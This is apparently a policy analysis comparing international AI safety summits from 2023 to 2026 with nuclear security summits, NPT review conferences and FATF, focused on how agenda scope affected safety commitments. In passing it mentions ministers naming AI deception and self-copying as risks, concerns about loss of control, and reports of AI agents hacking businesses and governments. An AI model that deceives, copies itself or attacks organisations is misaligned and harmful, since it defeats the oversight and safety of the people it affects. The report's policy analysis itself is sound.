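The French hosts had a much wider purpose. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* puts trusted AI systems first among the priorities, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", ahead of sharing the benefits, independent access to AI resources, and inclusive governance. On this account, France was adding to the earlier agenda rather than replacing it.

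The final text supports this only in part. In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants commended the first two summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not build on them. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the statement's priorities. The first is wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides. The second is that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", where safety is one of seven qualities. The others concern innovation without market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international coordination. The new projects, which included an observatory for AI's energy use and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI, also had little to do with safety.

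Critics expected this. *Leaked* (2025), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, printed a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January. The campaigner Andrea Miotti complained that the draft offered nothing on the global security risks of superintelligent AI, and Transformer thought the statement might be remembered as a missed opportunity. Civil society groups had also called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity, but for the opposite reason.

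The Élysée's text of 11 February 2025 listed 58 states as signatories, followed by organisations. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* gave 61 countries as the first signatories, and HRD counted 64 signatories, including bodies such as the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and the UK did not.

Britain and the United States seem to have had quite different reasons for not signing the statement. According to HRD, a British spokesperson said that it left global governance too unclear and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill quote another British explanation, that the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The American delegation did not immediately give a reason. The closest thing to one is Vice President JD Vance's warning at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing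 industry.

If Britain meant what it said, it withheld support partly because the statement contained too little on a subject close to the original agenda, as one would expect if the wider agenda had diluted the summit. Vance's objection suggests the opposite. A narrower text would have focused on advanced AI, which has prompted many of the proposals for new rules, and he might have liked it even less.

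### Delhi, February 2026

India organised the fourth summit around seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), earlier summits had emphasised risks and safeguards, and India wanted to show what AI could do for growth, inclusion and sustainability. This is a reasonable aim for a country where hundreds of millions of people might gain from better schools and clinics.

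The Delhi declaration uses neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety", as the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, claimed and the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) confirms. The closest passage is a short section on secure and trusted AI, in which governments observe that understanding the "potential security aspects" remains important and refer to industry-led voluntary measures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The governments also welcome a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which could help countries without an AI safety institute.

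The two words were missing at least nine days before the leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of 10 February that lacks both and is nearly identical to the final text. This was a revised draft, so an earlier version may have contained them. Governments still had more than a week to ask for a sentence on risk, and they either did not ask or did not insist.

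Endorsements grew after the summit. The Week reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 on 24 February. By 31 May the official list had 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. It includes the United States, China and the UK, but also Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which suggests that the text commits endorsers to very little.

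Britain's decision to sign in Delhi is hard to reconcile with its explanation for not signing in Paris the year before. The Delhi text contains no more on national security than the Paris text and is no clearer about global governance. Britain may have objected to particular wording in Paris and found nothing to object to in Delhi. Or it may have wanted to stay aligned with the United States both times, although its spokespeople did not give that as a reason.

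Leaders came to the Delhi summit, although Velasco had feared they would skip a general one. Heads of state and chief executives spent much of five days there (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). But besides the declaration, the result that made headlines was roughly $200 billion in investment pledges. A summit can be well attended and still give little attention to the subject it was founded to discuss.

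### How much was due to the agenda?

| Summit | Agenda | Who signed | Text on risk | Company promises | What it set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU, with the US, China and the UK | Warns of catastrophic harm, deliberate or not | Safety policies | Scientific report; UK institute |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, with the US and the UK but not China | Ministers name weapons, deception and self-copying | 16 companies set limits on risk and agree not to deploy above them | Network of institutes |
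| Paris, February 2025 | Trust, benefits, access, work, sustainability and governance | 58 states plus organisations (11 February 2025), with China but not the US or the UK | "Safe" is one of seven qualities; notes earlier commitments | Coalition for sustainable AI | Observatory for AI's energy use |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Seven themes, mostly about development | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund (31 May 2026), with the US, China and the UK | Neither "risk" nor "safety" | About $200 billion in investment pledges | Voluntary platforms, including one for testing tools |

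Commitments on safety grew from Bletchley to Seoul and then shrank twice. This mostly fits the claim that wider agendas dilute the summits, although the first widening did no visible harm. Bletchley and Seoul are also the cleanest comparison in the series, because the summits were only six months apart, Britain was a host both times, and the same governments were in power in London and Washington. But the themes added in Seoul were mild and stayed close to advanced AI, so the comparison is a fair test only of a small widening.

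The change from Seoul to Paris is much harder to interpret because so much else changed at the same time. Britain had elected a new government in July 2024, and President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. The change of American government could explain why the United States did not sign, but not why the agenda was so wide, since France must have planned most of it before Trump took office.

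The same American administration refused to endorse a broad text in Paris but endorsed an even broader one in Delhi, so breadth alone was not the obstacle. The Delhi text relies on voluntary measures and stresses national sovereignty, which would suit a government worried about regulation.

Larger membership is a weaker explanation than it looks, because even if the newcomers of 2026 cared less about safety, the older members did not have to give way to them. Of the 28 countries that had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the Delhi declaration. Those 26 included every country with a leading AI company, and they could have issued a separate statement on safety if the larger group had stood in their way.

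Host priorities probably weakened the summits more than wider agendas did, though the two are hard to separate because the host chooses the agenda. A government that cares mainly about investment or development will add those topics and put less work into the safety text. With such a host, even a summit on safety alone might have produced a short, empty declaration.

Commercial pressure also works partly through the host. A country that wants companies to announce data centres there has a reason not to spend the summit discussing how dangerous their products are. This pressure was surely stronger in 2026 than in 2023. But companies also signed the most demanding promises of the summit series, and some of them signed again in the autumn of 2026, when even more money was at stake.

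Another possible cause, unrelated to agendas or politics, is that governments can found an institute, commission a first scientific report or create a network only once. Even a series with a narrow agenda would probably have had fewer new things to announce at its fourth summit than at its first. The work that began at Bletchley and Seoul also continued outside the summits, so a thin declaration does not mean that testing had stopped.

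This leaves scope a smaller but still important role. A summit with a single subject fails publicly if its leaders have nothing to say about it, whereas a host with seven subjects can leave out the original one and still call the event a success. The wide agendas of Paris and Delhi made it much easier to drop safety, though they did not force anyone to do so.

### The narrower texts of autumn 2026

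Safety returned in initiatives outside the main summit series. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Just before the Bridgetown summit in late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video, according to the Élysée communiqué detailed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting followed up contacts between governments and AI companies at the G7 summit in June, and it ended with the Paris Call for AI Security, which covers only advanced AI. Its signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing such systems, particularly for risks from cyber attacks,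 from nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and from loss of control. These are almost exactly the two dangers Britain had chosen for Bletchley.

The duties are more detailed than those of 2023:

- Developers are to report publicly on what their systems can do and on their known risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and have a way to shut them down.
- Governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
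- All signatories are to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to put test results that are not sensitive into a public collection.

Cross-border liability would cover Mottley's example of the hacked bank in Barbados, at least if the harm were large enough. The French presidency presented the text as the first to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response, although 16 companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul. The new element seems to be that governments and companies signed the same document.

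Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists only six states among the first signatories on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations also signed. Just before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's technology envoy counted 17 states and 10 developers. On 23 November, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to RTTNews's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

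The narrow scope did not bring back the states that had signed at Bletchley. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch. The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists none of their countries among the first to sign. No EU official was on the list of participants, although the EU sets common AI rules for its members.

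Japan's position may help explain its absence. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more cooperation on assessing risks after the meeting, but stressed that states could supervise AI models in different ways. A narrow text can contain more demands than a broad one because it has room for detail, which gives some governments more to refuse. The communiqué sets no timetable or penalties, so even the signatories risk little by delaying.

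Macron hosted the talks behind both Paris texts. In February 2025, he presided over a broad statement with 58 states that contained hardly any new duties on safety. Twenty-one months later, he obtained specific duties from six states and ten companies. His interests as host are unlikely to have changed completely in that time, but the evidence had changed. In NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he says that people have already seen AI create real risks to collective security, and BetaKit connects the growing concern to agents that had hacked businesses and governments, or tried to. The discovery of the ozone hole had a similar effect on slow-moving talks. If incidents brought attention back to safety, the lack of them may have done as much as crowded agendas to limit the safety content of the 2025 and early 2026 texts.

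### Bridgetown, and what comes next

The UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Its organisers kept the agenda narrow by leaving out military AI, but widened it with a roundtable on access, inclusion and languages. The roundtable responded to developing countries' fear that they would miss the benefits of AI. The organisers planned no negotiated text, according to Head Topics, so no government could hold up an agreement on safety to win a point on access.

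Adding access to the agenda does not seem to have crowded out safety, the original topic. At the end, Guterres called on states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists six elements. Five are about safety, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and the sixth is support for every country that wants to put the others into practice. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that in his opening speech Guterres had described local testing as part of that support. His call therefore included access mainly as a means to safety, and in that form it competes least with the original task.

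The call has other weaknesses. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes it as a political appeal without firm money. Guterres wants about $3 billion to start a fund for AI capacity, but the final declaration names no donors. He also wants states to develop the framework within a year, but his term ends in December. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either government.

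The agenda excluded military AI, but Guterres used his speech to repeat his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons. This did not harm the summit because there was no text to negotiate.

The main summit series resumes in Geneva in June 2027. The stated Swiss agenda of prosperity and safe use is closer to Seoul's than to Delhi's. Britain has also said it will make AI a leading priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. By the Geneva summit, the first signatories of the Paris Call will have had seven months to publish test results, and the hosts could ask to see them.

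## What the nuclear security summits gained and lost by staying narrow

The hosts of the AI summits began to widen the agenda at the second meeting. The four nuclear security summits, which the United States launched in 2010, focused mostly on stopping terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. Many of the same governments also attend the review meetings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which cover almost every nuclear question together. The two forums allow a rough comparison between a narrow scope and a wide one.

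### Four summits on one problem

Terrorists would need highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb. They probably couldn't make either, so they would have to steal or buy it. In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and invited other leaders to Washington the following spring.

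| Summit | Countries | Change in the agenda | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | HEU and plutonium | Communiqué, work plan and national pledges |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | Adds radioactive sources and reactor safety | First group pledges |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | More on plutonium; the hosts also try to add military stocks | 35 countries promise to meet the aims of international guidance |
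| Washington, March to April 2016 | 52 | More on radioactive sources | Plans for five existing bodies; a contact group |

The leaders agreed on a communiqué at every summit, but the wording was weak because all of them had to accept it. In Seoul they often only "encouraged" states to act or asked them to "consider" acting, as Weitz (2012) notes in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*.

The firmer promises were voluntary. In 2010 more than 30 governments brought national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". Ukraine, for example, promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium. At the Seoul summit, groups of countries began to make joint pledges, or "gift baskets". Loukianova's *Improving Nuclear Security* cites a count by civil society researchers, who found that 42 of the 53 countries had signed at least one of the 13 gift baskets.

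A government that disliked a gift basket, a joint pledge by a group of willing states, could stay out but could not stop the others. Argentina, India and Russia objected to gift baskets in general because they thought the summits should act by consensus. Choubey suspects in *From Sprint to Marathon* that they wanted to avoid commitments.

The organisers kept disarmament and individual states' weapons programmes off the agenda. Weitz points out that other institutions already dealt with those subjects. According to *Keeping the lid on* (Kearns, 2010), American and British officials also wanted a manageable agenda. They feared that talks on disarmament would turn into a dispute about why some states may have nuclear weapons and others may not, which was bound to come up at the NPT conference a month later.

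The hosts did not invite Iran or North Korea, but India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and do not belong to the NPT, attended. These three would probably have been harder to attract to a meeting about disarmament, so the narrow subject seems to have helped bring in the countries whose attendance mattered most.

### Counting the results

The clearest result is the number of countries that got rid of their HEU and plutonium. According to Choubey, 52 countries had such material in 1992. Fourteen of them gave it up in the 17 years before the Prague speech and another 13 in the following five, which left 25. The yearly rate roughly tripled. Loukianova puts the earlier figure at 16 countries plus Taiwan, in which case the rate only doubled.

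The final totals also differ. Malin and Roth (2016), in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, call Argentina the 18th state to clear out its nuclear material since the summits began. Obama counted 14 nations and Taiwan, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2016), an investigative news organisation. He also said that countries had removed or secured 3.8 tons of material, enough for about 150 bombs.

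Some of this would have happened without the summits. Since 2004 the United States had run a programme to bring HEU back from research reactors around the world. By October 2008 it had removed 1,948 kilograms, or 43% of its target for 2015, so the target was about 4.5 tons. The amounts removed before and during the summits add up to more than that, which suggests the summits sped up the work, although the two amounts may not cover exactly the same material.

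The summits probably had a larger effect on the law. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended states' duties to protecting civilian material and facilities at home, but it could take effect only after two-thirds of the convention's parties had ratified it. According to Kearns, only 32 of the 142 parties had ratified it in April 2010, so at least 63 more still had to.

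In Seoul the leaders set a 2014 target for bringing the amendment into force, but they missed it. As the Hague summit approached, 16 of the participating countries had still not ratified it, including the hosts of the first two summits, according to the Arms Control Association's *How to Sustain Nuclear Security*. The amendment finally took effect in May 2016. Its progress is good evidence that leaders' attention mattered, because neglect had caused most of the delay.

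Weitz reports that governments had carried out more than 80% of their 2010 pledges by the time of the Seoul summit, but he does not say who counted or how. Governments chose their own pledges, and by his account many of these sped up projects already under way. The figure is therefore better evidence that governments kept their pledges than that the pledges were ambitious.

Even with such a narrow subject, the organisers struggled to say what would count as success. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House never publicly defined "vulnerable" material and soon began calling its four-year goal a four-year "effort".

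Nuclear security could also look very different depending on the measure. Kearns cites estimates by the nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn for reactors that used HEU in 2008. About 90% of them appeared to meet the recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, but only about 25% of the sites that needed better protection against a plausible attack had received it. According to Malin and Roth, at least six countries still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities by 2016, including the Netherlands, which had hosted the third summit.

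### Hospitals and damaged reactors

South Korea had no bomb material, and as host in 2012 it wanted the summit to cover radioactive sources too. Hospitals and factories use these in their equipment. Terrorists could combine one with ordinary explosives to make a "dirty bomb", which would be far less destructive than a nuclear bomb but could still cause panic and make part of a city unusable for years.

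Almost every country has such sources. Hibbs (2012), in *The Legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit*, thought the new topic should appeal to the many developing countries that had no HEU or plutonium and saw nuclear security as somebody else's problem.

The other addition followed the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima power plant. Safety experts try to prevent accidents and security experts try to prevent attacks, but a saboteur might be able to cause the same kind of damage as an accident. The Arms Control Association says that interest in the summits was already fading before Seoul, and that the disaster drew some leaders back.

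Neither addition seems to have harmed the original work. Between the Seoul and Hague summits, Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Sweden and Vietnam gave up the last of their weapons-usable nuclear material. The new topics were close to the old one, as they were at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The summits made modest progress on radioactive sources. In 2016, 28 countries signed a French-led pledge to make these sources more secure, and 23 promised to prepare better for a dirty bomb attack. The countries committed no specific money or staff, and the only international rules for radioactive sources remained a voluntary code from 2003.

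### The military stocks

The biggest dispute over scope was about military nuclear material. The Center for Public Integrity cites an estimate that 83% of the world's nuclear material is in military stockpiles, and other estimates range from about 80% to more than 85%. The summits formally covered these stocks, and in the first communiqué leaders reaffirmed that states must secure all their nuclear material, including the material in weapons. But almost all the practical work dealt with civilian material.

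Starting with civilian material was understandable. Armed forces keep their security arrangements secret, and the IAEA and the amended convention deal only with civilian use. A research reactor may also be easier to rob than a weapons store, so the military share of the risk may be smaller than its 83% share of the material.

Even so, military sites are not safe enough to ignore. In July 2012 a nun and several other peace activists broke through the perimeter fence at Y-12, a heavily guarded nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. The 3.8 tons that Obama mentioned were also only about 0.2% of the world's stocks, which Hibbs put at about 1,600 tons of weapons-grade uranium and 500 tons of plutonium.

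The Dutch hosts of the 2014 summit tried to get more attention for military material, without concrete results, but some governments volunteered information. The United States reported that it considered the IAEA's latest guidance when protecting its military stocks, and Russia said that it protected all its nuclear material at least as well as the guidance recommended. Choubey took this as a sign that states could reassure each other without giving away secrets. In 2016 the United States went a little further and published a detailed account of its military holdings. But no outsider could check how well any country was guarding its military material.

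The summits left out both disarmament and military stocks. Disarmament would have been an additional goal, but securing military stocks was part of the original one, because a thief could make the same bomb from military uranium as from civilian uranium. Governments made agreement much easier by keeping to civilian material, but they left most weapons-usable material outside the process.

### Was it a mistake to leave out disarmament?

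Shortly before the first summit, Kearns, then research director at BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, called the separation of nuclear security from disarmament "misguided". He feared that states without nuclear weapons would see the summit as another attempt to restrict them while the nuclear powers kept their advantage. If so, they would treat nuclear security as a Western concern and do little about it.

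He also argued that each goal depended on the other. Governments will not give up their last weapons if they think that others, or terrorists, could get enough material to build one. They would need all such material to be reliably accounted for and strongly protected.

Kearns was partly right about how the summits would look. Some states without nuclear weapons thought the agenda reflected American fears, according to the Arms Control Association, and some participants asked for disarmament to be added. Hibbs found developing countries wary of promises that would require money or staff, or limit their freedom of action.

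But there is little sign that the narrow scope reduced participation. More countries attended the second summit than the first, and some countries without nuclear weapons took on projects of their own. Canada helped Jamaica convert a research reactor to run without HEU, and Chile set up a regional group against nuclear smuggling.

The most important countries that held back do not fit Kearns's concern well. India, Pakistan and Russia did not join the main group pledge in The Hague, in which 35 countries promised to meet the aims of the IAEA's guidance and invite outside experts to review their nuclear security. India and China joined in 2016. All four countries have nuclear weapons, so a promise to discuss disarmament is unlikely to have persuaded them sooner.

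Kearns and the organisers also disagreed less than it might seem. He wanted leaders to acknowledge the link between nuclear security and disarmament in the communiqué and then concentrate on practical steps to protect material, without negotiating cuts in nuclear weapons at the summit. The negotiators agreed on wording about how nuclear security related to the NPT, including disarmament, though Loukianova lists this among the hardest parts of the text.

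### Russia stays away, and the summits end

The summits' narrow agenda did not protect them from a wider dispute. In autumn 2014 Russia announced that it would not help prepare the final summit, and President Vladimir Putin did not attend. Russia said it doubted the meeting's "added value", but Loukianova thinks the conflict over Ukraine was the more likely reason.

Russia's absence mattered because Russia and the United States held roughly 80% of the world's bomb material. Their long-standing joint programme to secure it had ended in December 2014. Malin and Roth suggested reviving cooperation through issue linkage, in which Russia would get the joint work on nuclear energy it wanted and the United States would get joint work on security. They did not expect this to happen soon.

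The other countries carried on without Russia and divided the future work among five existing bodies: the IAEA, the UN, the police organisation Interpol, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and a group of donor countries called the Global Partnership. But according to Pomper (2016), in *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger*, the plans largely restated what these bodies were already doing. Malin and Roth were similarly disappointed, and thought Russia's absence would also make the plans harder to carry out, because Russia had a leading role in all five bodies.

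A contact group of 29 countries agreed to keep meeting at least once a year, alongside the IAEA's annual conference. Any IAEA member could join, even if it had not attended the summits. Malin and Roth saw the open membership as an advantage, but worried that the group could become too large and varied for serious discussion. They did not expect the group or the five bodies to recreate the political momentum of the summits.

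The results most likely to last are those that do not depend on further meetings. A country that has shipped away its HEU has none left for thieves to steal, even if leaders turn to other subjects. The amended convention is legally binding, and its parties had to hold a review conference five years after it took effect. A promise to build a "security culture" among a power plant's staff is easier to forget. In that respect, the summits' narrow aim was an advantage, because governments could finish parts of the work before the series ended.

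### The wide forum: reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, rests on a three-part bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Every state has joined except India, Israel, Pakistan and a few others. Roughly every five years, the members hold a conference to review all three parts. Its final document requires unanimous approval, as Jiji Press notes in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

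| Conference | Final document? | Dispute at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yes | Last-minute talks settled the disputes |
| 2015 | No | A plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | Wording about Iran |

In 2026 diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks at the NPT Review Conference in New York. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted that the conference's document say Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

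Viet had tried to rescue an agreement by narrowing the text, which shrank from 13 pages in the first draft to eight in the fifth. He dropped paragraphs on North Korea's nuclear weapons and on safety at the Ukrainian power plant, apparently because Russia objected. A direct call for new arms talks between the United States and Russia also disappeared, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The cuts annoyed several European states, Japan and South Korea, and did not produce agreement. When all members must approve a single text, removing an issue that one state dislikes can make the text less attractive to the others.

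People disagree about what went wrong. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the last three review conferences all ended in deadlock over a single regional issue. He thinks the conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. This is an argument for narrowing the agenda only slightly, because the three parts of the treaty's bargain would remain.

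Others point to deeper disagreements among the treaty's members. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the war in Iran and partly to the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) reports that the five had already forced out every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations. Project Ploughshares' *Death by a Thousand Red Lines* reports that members were also deeply divided in 2022, well before Russia blocked the text. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Review Conference Outcome a Warning Sign* (2015) lists the slow pace of disarmament among the causes of that year's failure.

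The second explanation fits the evidence better. Without the dispute over Iran, the members might have adopted the 2026 text, but it would have achieved little on disarmament. The divisions have also outlasted the conference, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still finds them in all three parts of the bargain.

### What the two forums show about scope

The nuclear powers refused much the same thing in both forums. At the summits, they kept their military stocks out of the practical work. At the review conferences, where they could not keep disarmament off the agenda, they removed any firm commitments from the text. The conferences' wider scope gave other states the right to raise disarmament but not enough influence to get an agreement on it.

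The dispute over Ukraine shows how much the decision rule matters. Other countries still made their pledges when Russia stayed away in 2016, but Russia's objection in 2022 blocked the final document for everyone. The summits' narrower agenda may have helped, but the main difference was that Russia could not veto other countries' pledges. If the summits had required unanimity for everything, objections from Argentina, India and Russia could have blocked the gift baskets in The Hague.

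Scope also cannot explain why the review conferences sometimes succeed, because they covered the same three subjects whether they succeeded or failed. Members reached consensus in 2000, but the 2005 conference failed to adopt any decisions, as Johnson (2005) reported in *Spineless NPT Conference Papers Over Cracks and Ends with a Whimper*. In 2010 members again reached consensus and adopted a plan of action, although they watered down much of its language, according to Godsberg in *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document*. Changes in government and in relations between the major powers are more likely explanations.

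The earlier calculation about vetoes gives a rough idea of how much the wide agenda might reduce the chance of agreement. Only one of the last five conferences produced a final document, a success rate of 20%. If the three parts of the bargain were equally difficult and disputes about them were independent, each part would pass 58% of the time on its own, because 0.58³ is about 0.2. But the disputes over Ukraine and Iran look as if each would have blocked agreement on all three parts anyway, and five conferences are too few to show how much the wide agenda matters.

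Final documents may be the wrong measure of success anyway. Hudson Institute's *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2010) warns that agreement is not a success in itself. The treaty also stays in force when a review conference fails, although repeated failures damage its legitimacy. Most of its members have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, which they made as part of a wide bargain. Members could take disarmament off the conference agenda, but states without nuclear weapons would still expect the nuclear powers to keep their side of the bargain.

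The comparison has other limits. The summits were meetings of invited leaders who made voluntary promises, while the review conferences deal with legal duties that almost every state has accepted. The summits also had a rich sponsor in the United States. Obama's proposed 2012 budget included about $2.5 billion for international nuclear security, far more than the other participants were spending. Agreement was also likely because no government wants terrorists to have a nuclear bomb. Some of the summits' success probably came from this easy subject rather than from the narrow agenda.

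### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies play a leading role in developing it, and that it is digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful when the technologies differ, for example by showing which policies would not work for AI.

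The summits' best result, clearing countries of dangerous material, would be hard to repeat with AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, ship it out and confirm that it has gone, but a country that deletes an AI model may have copies elsewhere, and another developer could train a similar one. Terrorists also cannot make highly enriched uranium, so locking up what exists solves most of the problem. An AI safety body would have to keep up with new systems, some of them more dangerous than the last. An AI summit series would therefore find it much harder to finish its work and close.

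States may also have more to lose from restricting AI than from securing nuclear material. A government that guards its uranium better gives up no military advantage, and one that returns highly enriched uranium from an old research reactor may lose very little. But a government that makes its companies hold back an advanced model could fall behind its rivals. Even a narrow AI body may therefore face the kind of resistance that the nuclear powers showed over disarmament.

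On the other hand, AI governance has an advantage in public attention. Hibbs thought many leaders and nuclear professionals doubted the threat of nuclear terrorism because no terrorist had ever set off a nuclear bomb. AI agents have already attacked real organisations, so supporters of an AI safety body have less need to persuade leaders that the danger exists.

Excluding military systems would probably also weaken an AI body less than excluding military material weakened the nuclear summits, at least while armed forces and civilians use the same models. Better locks at a civilian reactor do not protect uranium in a weapons store, but tests of a civilian AI model can reveal faults that the military version shares. If armed forces trained their own models in secret, a civilian body might not know those models existed.

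## What happened when security bodies took on new tasks

The nuclear security summits kept much the same task throughout. Three other security bodies lasted longer and took on new work. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began with money laundering and added the funding of terrorism and of weapons programmes. The Global Partnership began with weapons stocks in the former Soviet Union and moved on to other regions and to biological security. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) grew out of border talks and now also deals with trade, development and AI.

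### From drug money to terrorism

The G7 set up FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their profits came from. A drug gang might pass its cash through a restaurant's accounts so that it looks like payment for meals.

*The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism* (Zagaris, 2004) describes how governments merged their measures against money laundering with new ones against terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. FATF became responsible for both, and in 2012 it added measures against proliferation financing, the funding of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

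FATF was an obvious choice for work on terrorist financing because its tools were already in place. Banks have to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit, which passes leads to the police. Governments could use the same records and the same unit to find terrorists' money, while a new body would have had to build the whole system again.

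However, the tools work less well against terrorist financing than against money laundering. Laundering makes criminal money look legal, but a terrorist may fund an attack from legal wages. A bank that looks for accounts receiving more than $10,000 in cash a month may well catch the gang's restaurant, but it will miss a man who saves $500 from his salary to hire a van for an attack. FATF (2025) warned of a growing threat from such lone attackers, who raise small sums from legal sources and petty crime.

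Some of FATF's new work on proliferation financing does help its original work against money laundering. North Korea stole $1.5 billion from ByBit, a cryptocurrency company, in February 2025, according to a separate FATF report on proliferation financing (2025). Anyone who steals that much has to launder it, so investigators who trace the money are working against both laundering and weapons programmes.

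### Peer reviews and public lists

FATF's recommendations are not legally binding. FATF relies on peer reviews, in which experts from several governments examine another country and publish the results. In April 2022 FATF had 39 members, but nine regional bodies used the same method, so the system covered more than 200 countries and territories.

Reviewers give each country two sets of marks, one for whether its laws meet each of FATF's 40 recommendations and one for how well it achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as prosecuting launderers. FATF (2022) reviewed the results for 120 countries and found that 76% had satisfactory laws overall, but only 21% were effective overall.

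FATF may look more closely at a country that fails 20 of the 40 recommendations, fails three of a core group of six, or gets the lowest mark on six of the 11 outcomes. If the weaknesses are serious, FATF publicly names the country and agrees an action plan with it. Countries under increased monitoring go on the "grey list", and the worst cases go on the "black list". By April 2022 FATF had named more than 80 countries, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process.

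FATF's six core recommendations show how fully governments took on each new task. Two of them concern terrorist financing. One requires countries to make it a crime, and the other requires them to freeze terrorists' assets. None specifically concerns proliferation financing. Failing on proliferation financing still counts towards the other totals, but terrorist financing is linked much more directly to FATF's strongest sanction.

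### Does listing work through the markets?

FATF's listing of countries seems to have changed their laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. She argues that international banks treat a listing as a sign of risk and move resources out of the country, which makes it costly for the government to do nothing. If she is right, an enforcement method that FATF had developed for money laundering also worked for terrorist financing, a task it added later.

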